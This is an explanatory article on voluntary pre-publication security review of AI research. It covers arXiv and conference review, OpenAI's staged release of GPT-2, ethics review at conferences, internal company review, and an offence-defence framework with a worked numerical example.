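# Voluntary pre-publication security review of AI research

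## What a pre-publication security review is

A pre-publication security review assesses, before a research paper is made public, whether its contents would help someone cause serious harm. In a voluntary system, no law requires authors to submit their work or to follow the reviewer's advice. Cryptographers, nuclear physicists and life scientists have tried some version of the idea. AI researchers have discussed it since at least 2018, usually as an exception to their field's habit of publishing nearly everything.

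Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, called the practice "pre-publication risk assessment", meaning working out what would happen if a particular capability became widely available, then deciding whether to publish it and how much. Their definition includes both judging the danger and deciding what to publish. In a voluntary system, the reviewer does the first and the author does the second, so each depends on the other's good faith. The author hands unpublished work to someone who could leak or exploit it, and the reviewer gives advice that the author is free to ignore.

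### The steps of a review

Suppose a university group has written a paper on copying a particular person's voice. Brundage and colleagues used voice copying as their example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. At the time, a company called Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer it as a service.

The group first decides whether to submit the paper for review. Reviewers cannot seek it out, because people outside the group may not know the work exists. Authors who see no danger in their work have no reason to ask for a review, and they may be poor judges of whether it is dangerous. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, points out that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment. A voluntary system will tend to miss dangers that authors have not noticed, unless people working in risky areas routinely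 submit everything.

If the group does submit, the reviewer reads the draft, perhaps along with the code and the trained model, and considers what readers could do with this material that they could not do before. For example, a fraudster might telephone an accounts clerk in the manager's voice. Brundage and colleagues had in mind disinformation and automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to each victim). They also saw a reason to publish, since people who test an organisation's defences with its permission may need the same tools as attackers.

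The reviewer then makes a recommendation, which will often be to publish the paper as it stands. Partnership on AI expects openness to be the responsible choice in most cases. For the voice paper, the reviewer might recommend withholding the trained model, or waiting until someone has built a tool that detects copied voices.

The authors can accept the advice, negotiate or refuse it, but conferences and funders may limit their choice. Partnership on AI foresees, for example, that a conference might reject a paper because its authors responsibly withheld their training data, or that a funder might require grantees to publish everything openly.

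Last, the authors publish the paper in some form or shelve it. Brundage and colleagues described a scale of openness that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm's steps), to source code with a trained model and tutorials. The less the authors share, the more skill and computing power anyone else needs to reproduce the result, which slows criminals and legitimate researchers alike. Many machine-learning groups already stop partway along this scale, releasing source code without the hyperparameters (the settings that make training work well).

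A partial release works only if the authors withhold the right parts. In another Partnership on AI scenario, an organisation publishes parts of its research that it wrongly judges harmless, and a student reconstructs the whole system from them. Even withholding the right parts may provide only temporary protection.

### Research that raises security concerns

Research on voice copying is dual-use, meaning it is done for good ends but people can also use it to do harm. The term often contrasts peaceful with military uses, but Brundage and colleagues extended it to beneficial and harmful ends in general. Their older examples were chemicals that can be used in weapons, biological engineering, nuclear technology and cryptography. They thought AI was similar to cryptography in many ways. Both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and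 can protect people as well as harm them. Governments had tried to control cryptographic algorithms through export rules, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Brundage and colleagues saw the difficulties of that attempt as a lesson in poor regulation, and thought AI policy might do well to avoid the same approach.

Dual use on its own is a weak test, since almost any AI method has some harmful application. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 concept of an information hazard is more precise. It is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Instructions for building a thermonuclear weapon are an obvious example. The information has to be true because a method for copying voices that does not work endangers hardly anyone. Bostrom's concept also covers knowledge that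 harms the person who learns it, but a security reviewer is concerned with adversaries who would use the knowledge against others.

The reviewer's report can also be an information hazard, because a clear account of how someone might misuse a paper could be more useful to a criminal than the paper itself. Partnership on AI has raised this problem and suggested that authors might submit a paper with a discussion of risks that would not be published.

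AI research can create such hazards in different ways. Some research, like the voice paper, makes misuse easier by giving people a tool they could not have invented. Other research uses AI to produce dangerous knowledge in another field. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. A paper of that kind needs to be reviewed by a cryptographer rather than a machine learning specialist.

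A paper can also cause concern without describing anything harmful. Suppose a new training method lets a developer build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. Publishing it would help universities and small firms, but it would also help a hostile state or a careless competitor catch up. How much that matters depends on who is lagging and what they would do with the gain, which a reviewer cannot learn from the paper.

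It is also hardest to tell a security reason for secrecy from a commercial one when the research is about training methods. Brundage and colleagues observed that when AI researchers withheld results in 2018, they usually did so to protect intellectual property, and they warned against using fears of misuse as an excuse when the real motive was competition. A company that already wants to keep a method secret will find a cautious reviewer convenient, which gives its rivals some reason to doubt the review.

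### How it differs from other reviews

Peer reviewers judge whether research is sound, and they favour papers that are correct, clear and easy to reproduce. If a paper describes a dangerous method, those qualities also make the method easier to misuse, so a security reviewer may worry most about the papers that peer reviewers like best. Security review also needs to happen earlier than peer review, because machine-learning researchers commonly post their papers online before peer review begins.

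Research-ethics review protects the people who take part in a study. At universities, Institutional Review Boards carry it out, and Partnership on AI notes that they generally do their work before the research takes place. The voice group could obtain consent from every volunteer, pay them fairly and guard their recordings, and still publish work that helps fraudsters. Some machine-learning conferences run ethics reviews that consider wider harms, but only after researchers submit a finished paper.

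Classification is compulsory secrecy. In the United States, only officials with the training and legal authority may decide to release classified information, and they can release all of it, part of it or none. American nuclear weapons policy treats some information as "born secret", meaning it is secret by default and officials may declassify it only after a formal evaluation. A voluntary review can have much the same range of outcomes, and Partnership on AI suggested studying partial release as a model for AI. But under a voluntary review, the paper is published unless the author decides otherwise.

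The practice most similar to pre-publication review is government testing of AI models before release, which also concerns security and is also described by American officials as voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) set out how companies could choose to share models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department office, when those models have materially new capabilities. The AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook* describes a White House process for reviewing models before release, under a framework that only the participating companies may see. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 established a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities.

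All of these involve studying a system. Testers give the model tasks and see what it can do, whereas a reviewer of papers has a text and must estimate what its readers could do. A paper on a new training method may come with no model to test. The results can also differ because a company can keep a capable model on its own servers, limit how fast customers use it, cut off those who abuse it and withdraw it from service. None of those controls applies to a paper that explains how to build the same model, and nobody can recall the paper once thousands of people have downloaded it.

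Review described as voluntary may not be fully voluntary in either setting. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government with that record. Constantin (2026) reported in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the NSA is also weighing rules on AI research in cryptography that could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings. If the government made such rules binding, review in that field would no longer be voluntary and would be much closer to classification.

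### The 2018 proposal

The idea entered the debate on AI largely through a report by Brundage and colleagues, which followed a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The report's 26 authors included academics, OpenAI employees and a member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In discussing openness, they asked whether some results, for example in digital security or adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on learning systems), should undergo "some kind of risk assessment to determine what level of openness is appropriate".

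But they added that such measures might be "premature today", because critical systems did not yet make wide use of AI and researchers did not know well enough which technical work mattered most for security. They did not say what conditions would make the measures appropriate. They stressed the benefits of openness and said they wanted to start a discussion, not to propose a specific solution.

Brundage and colleagues cited precedents from computer security and biotechnology. Computer-security researchers often publish a proof of concept, which shows that a weakness is real, but leave out a fully working attack. Some leading conferences in that field include such considerations in their submission criteria. In biotechnology, by their account, very few papers are restricted, so the harm to open science may be small. Restrictions are common in computer security, where researchers and software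 makers negotiate how long to wait before publication. Brundage and colleagues reasoned that if restriction became common in AI too, the field would need institutions to balance the competing interests. They imagined bodies that would hold back a paper until safeguards existed, while its authors kept the credit for being first.

Their doubt is somewhat weaker now, because a weakness in the internet's encryption is clearly security-relevant even without a theory of which research is. Machine-learning methods are still difficult to judge. The authors asked whether anyone can say in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities people will abuse. Voice copying was a fairly safe guess, but it is much harder to predict whether people will abuse a general improvement in training. The authors also asked what sort of assessment AI researchers would be willing to consider, and how the field could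 adopt one without regulation. A voluntary system needs answers to those last two questions to get far, however good its reviewers are at spotting danger.

As of December 2026, no standing body appears to review AI papers in general for security risk. Partnership on AI has noted that some organisations are exploring internal reviews, and has raised the idea of a pool of outside experts, under non-disclosure agreements, to advise on difficult cases. The closest existing body is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break in an encryption method. It launched amid online rumours of AI advances against encryption, as Otto (2026) reported in late November in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice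 Cryptography* (2026) dealt with mathematical results that Anthropic had shared with several members two weeks earlier. But the group only covers cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in methods of encryption. Researchers with a worrying paper on voice copying, or on a cheaper way to train a powerful model, would have to find their own reviewer.

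## Open publication in machine learning and the reviews it already has

Publishing a machine-learning paper takes very little effort, much less than finding a security reviewer. Authors usually begin with a preprint, a version they post publicly before peer review. Most use arXiv, a free website run by a non-profit organisation. Volunteer moderators check that each paper fits its subject category and has some scholarly value. They do not referee it, and their job does not include assessing whether someone could misuse the results.

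### From preprint to trained model

*Monthly Submissions* (2026) records 2,980,812 papers submitted to arXiv across all subjects by 12 March 2026. Machine learning falls mostly under computer science, for which *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 new papers, or about 375 a day, and another 15,395 cross-listed from other subjects. Reviewing one year's computer science papers at an hour each would take about 80 people working full time. Reviewing only AI research would take fewer, because many of these papers have nothing to do with AI.

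Machine-learning researchers compete for recognition mainly at conferences, not in journals. The three main ones are NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML, whose initials stand for International Conference on Machine Learning. The latest complete figures are from NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026.

| Conference | Papers submitted | Papers accepted |
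|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 |

The rows overlap because authors often resubmit rejected papers to the next conference. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), that year's acceptance rate of 24.52% was in line with earlier years. The number of papers is still growing fast. In *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) counted 7,896 accepted main-track papers, almost 50% more than in 2025.

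Alongside the paper, authors may publish their code and, if they have trained a model, its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without repeating the training, which may have been by far the most expensive part of the project. NeurIPS (2026) strongly encourages authors to release code and data for accepted papers. However, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few researchers always publish systems that others can run, though they did not think this justified further restriction.

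The order of events matters a great deal for security review. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a full-paper deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September. Reviewing ran from 29 May to 25 June, according to NeurIPS's (2026) timetable for reviewers of its datasets track, which follows the main track's schedule. Authors who posted a preprint on deadline day made their work public more than three weeks before any reviewer started on it and about twenty weeks before the conference decided on it.

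NeurIPS deliberately allows preprints of papers under review, because the organisers want authors to have "the date-stamp of a public preprint" and to share their work promptly. They ask reviewers not to look for preprints, but only to keep the review anonymous. ICLR goes further and posts submissions online, without the authors' names, while reviewers are still reading them. Rejected papers can still circulate, and NeurIPS gives their authors two weeks to choose to make them public on OpenReview, the website that handles its reviewing.

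Conference review is poorly suited to catching dangerous papers, because a review can keep a method private only if it happens before the preprint is posted.

### Why researchers defend openness

Machine-learning researchers have fought for open publication more than once. In 2001, forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned over its restricted access and backed a free alternative, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In 2018, when the publisher of *Nature* announced the subscription journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, thousands of researchers signed a statement pledging not to submit to it or review for it. Whittlestone and Ovadya cited that backlash as evidence of how strong the field's norm of open publication is.

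Openness lets other people find mistakes. Partnership on AI warns that without openness researchers may fall into groupthink, and adds that newcomers learn the field partly by repeating published experiments. NeurIPS expects every submission to include enough information for others to reproduce the results.

Publication is also how researchers get credit, and credit depends on the publication date. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so reviewers would not generally mark a submission down for resembling one. Earlier papers counted as prior work, even if they were only preprints. If a group held a paper back for a security review, a rival could post the same idea in the meantime, and the group's paper would no longer look new. In one Partnership on AI scenario, a researcher loses credit for a discovery in a similar way because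 there was no way to register it without publishing it in full. In another, a talented young researcher chooses an employer with no internal review because publishing everything is better for a career.

Poorer institutions have the most to lose from restriction, because they can read arXiv for free and build on models they could never afford to train. Whittlestone and Ovadya listed losing such access as a risk of caution, since it could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Openness also lets outsiders check companies' claims about their own systems, which companies have an obvious interest in being the only ones to examine. NeurIPS asks authors who release code or models to include the information that outside auditors would need.

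Publishing a dangerous technique can help people defend against it. Partnership on AI considers openness particularly valuable in high-stakes research because it lets others work on reducing the harm and the public discuss the risks. Whether attackers or defenders gain more varies from paper to paper.

The strength of these arguments depends on the restriction. A month's delay barely hinders error-checking or access, but an author could lose priority because of it. Withholding a model's weights doesn't affect priority and mainly hurts groups that cannot train their own. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that most disagreements stemmed from specific beliefs, such as how serious misuse would be and whether one group's restraint achieves anything if another group will soon build the same thing. People also disagreed about how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. In 2019 a researcher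 could reasonably think that such systems were far enough off for new publication norms to wait. The encryption findings of 2026 make that view harder to defend.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The best-known attempt to restrict a machine-learning result began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. This language model, a system trained to predict the next word, could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published a technical paper the same day but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training data and training code. It cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing.

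OpenAI then released the larger versions one at a time: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Partnership on AI calls this approach staged release. The aim is to see how people use a weaker version before releasing a stronger one, and to leave time for work on defences.

Many prominent researchers openly criticised the decision to withhold the model, though others supported it. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who suggested that withholding it was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

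The charge of futility had some merit, because OpenAI had published the method and anyone with enough money and skill could repeat it. By the end of May, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had described Grover, a model the same size as GPT-2 that could both write and detect fake news. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, released a replica of the full GPT-2, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI had said in February that others could reproduce the work, and that it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. By that standard, withholding the model gave the field about six months.

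Tests of Grover also supported the argument that publication helps defenders. Zellers and colleagues found that Grover was the best detector of its own fake articles, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best other detector. A laboratory that withholds a text generator may therefore be withholding the best tool for detecting its output.

OpenAI spent the nine months collecting evidence, which Irene Solaiman and colleagues reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly higher than the version already available, which scored 6.72. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

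That last finding is hard to interpret because there was no immediate, full release of GPT-2 for comparison. The delay may have helped, or OpenAI may have overestimated the demand for machine-written propaganda. The method's limits are clearer. OpenAI assessed misuse before it released the weights but after it had decided to publish the paper, so it could withhold the model but not the idea. It also judged its own work, so researchers who suspected a publicity stunt had no independent assessment of the danger to consult, and some never accepted that the caution was sincere.

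### Ethics review at conferences

Conferences began by asking authors to write about the harm their work could do. In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers in computer science expect papers to discuss negative effects as well as benefits. NeurIPS adopted a version of this in 2020, requiring every submission to include a broader impact statement. Technical reviewers could also flag a paper on ethical grounds, and specialists in AI ethics would then read it if it was otherwise good enough to accept.

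The conference received more than 9,000 submissions, and its programme chairs reported that only 13 went through ethics review. They rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more fully or removing a problematic dataset. These numbers cover every kind of ethical concern, including breaches of the privacy of people in a dataset, so they probably overstate how often anyone acted on a fear of misuse.

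NeurIPS has since replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Under the 2026 rules, authors must complete it but need not write a section on broader impact. A reviewer with a serious ethical concern can choose from eight categories on the review form, including "safety and security" and "deception and harassment". The paper then goes to ethics reviewers. Their comments go to the authors, who can reply, and to the technical reviewers and the area chair (the senior researcher handling the paper). In extreme cases the programme chairs, but not the ethics reviewers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

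Some of NeurIPS's standards deal directly with misuse. The conference refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It asks authors to consider whether people could use their technology to injure, defraud or impersonate others. Those who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. Those who expose a security weakness should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

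In practice, though, reviewers mostly check whether authors have thought about the danger, not how great it is. NeurIPS gives its reviewers the example of a paper that "fails to discuss dual-use implications". The conference might ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere. A full description of the possible misuse would have met the objection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being frank about negative effects. Rewarding frankness encourages the honesty that any voluntary review depends on, but it does not keep a dangerous method private.

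The reproducibility rule can also discourage caution. Authors whose code is incomplete or will not run must explain why. The organisers suggest specialised hardware and proprietary software as possible reasons. They do not mention danger, although they do not present the list as complete. An author who withheld code for security reasons would rely on the goodwill of reviewers instructed to value reproducibility.

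A published review could itself make misuse easier. NeurIPS asks reviewers with a clear major concern to describe it in the main text of the review, and it publishes the reviews of accepted papers. If a reviewer explained exactly how to misuse a method and the conference accepted the paper, the explanation would become public.

Staffing limits what ethics reviewers can notice. NeurIPS had 641 of them in 2025, against 21,921 technical reviewers. To cover every submission, each would have had to read about 34 papers. Instead, they see the papers that technical reviewers flag, and a technical reviewer may know no more about criminals or hostile states than the authors do. NeurIPS (2026) recruited that year's ethics reviewers through an open call that it invited readers to share with colleagues. An open call may be a good way to find people who understand consent and data protection, but most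 authors would not want the reader of an unpublished attack method to be chosen this way.

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) argued that ethics reviews of language technology research concentrate on a study's effects on individual subjects and give less attention to its wider effects on society. Drawing on a small survey of researchers, they wrote a short checklist on dual use that conferences could add to their existing ones. They wanted authors to consider misuse late in a project as well as at the start, because potential harm is often clearer once the code or model exists. That is sensible, but authors who first see the checklist when they submit to a conference may already have posted the preprint.

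In 2026, ICLR's organisers required authors to disclose any use of AI tools and checked papers for references that did not exist. Software flagged suspicious references, at least three people checked each flagged paper, and the chairs rejected every paper in which they confirmed an invented reference. A large conference could do this because people can look up whether a cited paper exists, but they have no equivalent way to look up whether a new technique would help a fraudster.

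A user exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the same conference's submissions. ICLR soon received reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The flaw had existed for three weeks before the user exploited it. The papers were already public, so the leak exposed no secret research. But a security reviewer would hold papers that are not public, and authors who remember the leak may want better protection than a conference website offers before they share one.

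NeurIPS reviewers may not use ideas from submissions before publication, discuss submissions with outsiders or paste them into AI tools that the organisers have not approved. These rules protect authors from having their ideas stolen. But NeurIPS has more than 20,000 reviewers, too many for the organisers to vet individually, as they would need to if the papers were dangerous.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

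In 2021, after consulting people across the field, Partnership on AI published a white paper with six recommendations. It recommended that individual researchers disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and make it normal to discuss them. Heads of research groups should review those consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process to evaluate papers for risk.

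The last of these comes closest to a security review. A separate process would let people with the right expertise judge the risk, and technical reviewers would not have to weigh it against scientific merit. But if a conference ran it on the usual timetable, many of the papers would already be public, as with ethics review. Only the advice to heads of research groups would reliably take effect early enough, because they can change or stop a project before there is a paper. Whittlestone and Ovadya had suggested assessing risk at the start for a similar reason, but they recognized that this is difficult because much AI research develops general abilities whose uses nobody can foresee at that stage.

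Under voluntary review, a researcher who reports a danger risks delaying a colleague's paper and gets nothing for it. Praise for people who find problems addresses this weakness. Partnership on AI has also suggested giving professional credit to people who spot overlooked risks in public discussions of new research. That might work for ordinary harms, but discussing a serious security risk in public would defeat the purpose of reviewing the work before publication.

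Partnership on AI had no power to impose any of this, and it recognised that organisations acting alone could undermine one another. In one of its scenarios, an organisation delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor launches a similar system without any in the meantime. The careful organisation loses its lead and the public gains no protection. This would discourage other companies from being careful, even if they believed the danger was real.

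### Review inside companies

A company can review research at the right time, before a preprint is posted, because it can require staff to get approval and can refuse it. In 2019 Google said that it did not make research available "without first reviewing the potential risks for abuse". According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, Google considered the scale of the likely benefit and harm, how unusual the work was and what could be done to reduce the harm. These are sensible things for a security reviewer to consider.

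Partnership on AI envisaged reviews ranging from a checklist for each researcher to a process with several stages of approval. It thought companies had selfish reasons to adopt them, including fewer legal problems and more public trust. The main practical risk was delay, since researchers may find ways around a review that takes too long. Partnership on AI therefore suggested clearing low-risk papers quickly and reviewing the rest closely. It also worried that if internal review became the industry standard, small organisations would struggle to pay for it.

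A company's reviewers have several interests to protect. Partnership on AI noted that a company might publish too much to win users for its software, or too little to keep an advantage over competitors. Outsiders may not know that a paper has been withheld, and if they do, they cannot see why.

Google researchers have questioned the company's motives. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had added another review for papers on sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. None of this concerned research that would help an attacker. But researchers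 who have seen managers use a review to protect the company's image will find it harder to believe those managers when they say a paper is dangerous.

Meanwhile, frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, were publishing less. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in a detailed paper, but let people use the model only through its own servers. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons but did not explain how much each had counted. It also withheld GPT-4 itself, whereas in 2019 it had withheld a model but published the method.

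Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had also made its approval process for papers stricter and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they could not imagine the company now publishing its papers on the transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies most of today's language models. Rival companies, including OpenAI, had built their products on it, so Google had a good commercial reason for the new rules, whatever their effect on security.

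According to one account in the same report, DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared that publication would look like retaliation against a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses, and said that it routinely published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix them. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because DeepMind's review was private.

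Meta, long one of the most open large companies, also tightened its rules. *The Information* reported in October 2025 that papers from Meta's fundamental research laboratory would have to pass an additional review before publication, which caused discontent among staff.

Outside reviewers have since taken part in at least one case. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its assessment of Anthropic's results on encryption, so other researchers could read an opinion from outside the company. GPT-2's critics had no such opinion to read in February 2019.

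## Judging whether a paper is dangerous

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the security profession's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to replicate the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that lessons from software might not carry over to AI. They proposed a way to judge a paper's offence-defence balance, meaning whether publishing it would help people who want to misuse the result more than it would help people trying to stop them.

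Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

### The offence-defence framework

Publication adds little danger if attackers would get the result anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering all likely attackers, not just the most capable. A foreign intelligence service may employ researchers who could invent a new way of copying voices, but a gang of fraudsters probably does not.

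Authors often argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That makes sense for a norm that most researchers will follow, because if every group publishes when it expects to be overtaken, the field will never hold anything back. Their approach is less convincing for a voluntary reviewer that few groups consult, because a group that has never heard of the reviewer may soon publish the same method.

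Attackers must also be able to use what they read. They have to find and understand the paper, and they may need money, equipment or know-how that it does not supply. Even a purely defensive paper can help them, since a forger can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. The central idea matters most to experts who had nearly worked it out, code to people who could not write it, and a trained model to people who could not afford to train one. A reviewer who knows which group is the likely threat can ask the authors to withhold the part that group lacks.

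Defenders may also already know what the paper would teach them. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody has noticed the one the paper describes, but it adds little when the misuse is obvious. To be useful, the warning must also prompt people to work on a defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards papers on attacks more than papers on defences, while acknowledging the opposing view that researchers must understand the threats first. If an attack paper mainly inspires more attack papers, a reviewer should expect publishing it to provide less protection.

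The last factor is whether anyone can fix the weakness and how easily the fix would spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. A website's owner, by contrast, can protect every user with one change to the site's code.

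Applied to a software flaw and to the voice-copying paper, the framework gives roughly these answers:

| Factor | Flaw in widely used software | Method for copying voices |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Few could invent it, but more could copy it from a paper |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, once they have working attack code | Easily, with code and a trained model |
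| Can defenders use it? | Yes, the maker must know the flaw to fix it | Partly, to build detectors and warn people |
| Can anyone fix the weakness? | Usually within weeks, by an update | Only by changing how people recognise each other on the telephone |

These answers matter more when the possible harm is greater. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend comparing every available form of release, because a paper that is dangerous with its code may be harmless without it.

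### Why openness may protect less in AI

Publishing a software flaw often improves security because the maker can write a patch in weeks that removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. AI misuse more often exploits human habits. By 2019 criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted the value of simply warning the public about machine-written text, because people who learn to distrust everything will distrust true information as well.

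Detectors are only a partial answer. When the developers of Grover, the fake-news generator, used a detector to filter out the articles it flagged, the remaining articles were harder to detect. A detector for copied voices might need access to private calls, and it would sometimes misidentify real people as machines. Large technology companies, which would have to build many of these defences, employ their own AI researchers and might have made the discovery without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in "a significant fraction of cases", more often than publishing software flaws does.

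*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from computer security. It credits an active research community with making software more robust, and criticises AI companies whose terms of service forbid or discourage the search for flaws in their products. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a developer can often fix a flaw in its own AI system once someone reports it, much as a software maker can. Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly worried about people using AI against somebody else, who may have no fix available.

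AI that finds flaws in ordinary software falls between these cases. It can help attackers, but software makers can often patch the flaws it finds. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help, and shared it with 50 organisations that used it to find and patch flaws in their own software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that flaw-finding tools can help both attackers and defenders, and that many questions about how to favour defence remain open. In biosecurity, it cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. These findings support the claim that the balance between attack and defence varies by field, but they do not show how often publication does harm.

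The framework's assumptions about skill have held up less well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models trained on data from which text on dual-use biology had been removed. The models scored much lower on questions about the subject, but they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with a question. The experiment used test questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and did not measure real attacks, but it suggests that a reader who does not understand a dangerous paper could give it to a model that can use it. That would widen the Goldilocks zone to include less skilled people. AI may also help attackers discover results themselves, which would make withholding the paper less effective.

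Authors sometimes make this assessment themselves. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how people can influence the answers of AI search engines by posting material online, and gave reasons for publishing despite the risk. Companies already sell such services, so attackers can buy the know-how. Defenders need the measurements to decide what to fix first, and policymakers need them to see how serious the problem is. The researchers withheld the templates and tools that would make manipulation easier. This is a sensible use of the framework, but authors who want to publish have an interest in finding that attackers already have the know-how. An outside reviewer could check whether the services on sale include what the paper would reveal.

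### A worked example

Suppose a paper describes a new way of finding software flaws, and publishing it would bring 8 units of benefit (the numbers here are invented). If it were published immediately, attackers would use it to do 10 units of harm in the first three months, while software makers were still fixing the flaws, and 2 units afterwards. The reviewer could instead suggest a three-month delay and tell the makers in the meantime. The delay would avoid the early harm but reduce the benefit by 1 unit, because other researchers would get the method later.

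If the makers cannot fix the flaws, attackers can go on exploiting them, and the later harm rises from 2 to 12.

| Decision | Makers can fix the flaws | Makers cannot fix the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 8 − 10 − 2 = −4 | 8 − 10 − 12 = −14 |
| Delay three months | 8 − 1 − 2 = +5 | 8 − 1 − 12 = −5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

It is best to delay a paper if the software can be fixed and to withhold it if not. A reviewer can't tell which applies from the paper alone, so someone has to ask the software makers whether a fix is possible.

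The value of a delay also depends on what happens during the three months. If the authors told nobody, the makers would begin repairs only on publication. The harm would come three months later, and the total would be 8 − 1 − 10 − 2, or −5, which is worse than publishing at once. If attackers already had the method, publication would add no harm, and a delay would only reduce the benefit from 8 to 7.

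A reviewer may not know whether a fix is possible. If the chance of a fix is *p*, delaying and then publishing regardless is worth 5*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 5, which beats withholding only if a fix is more likely than not. Another option is to wait three months and publish only if the makers have succeeded. With even odds, that is worth half of +5 and half of 0, or +2.5, but the authors must trust the reviewer enough to agree to a delay that might become indefinite.

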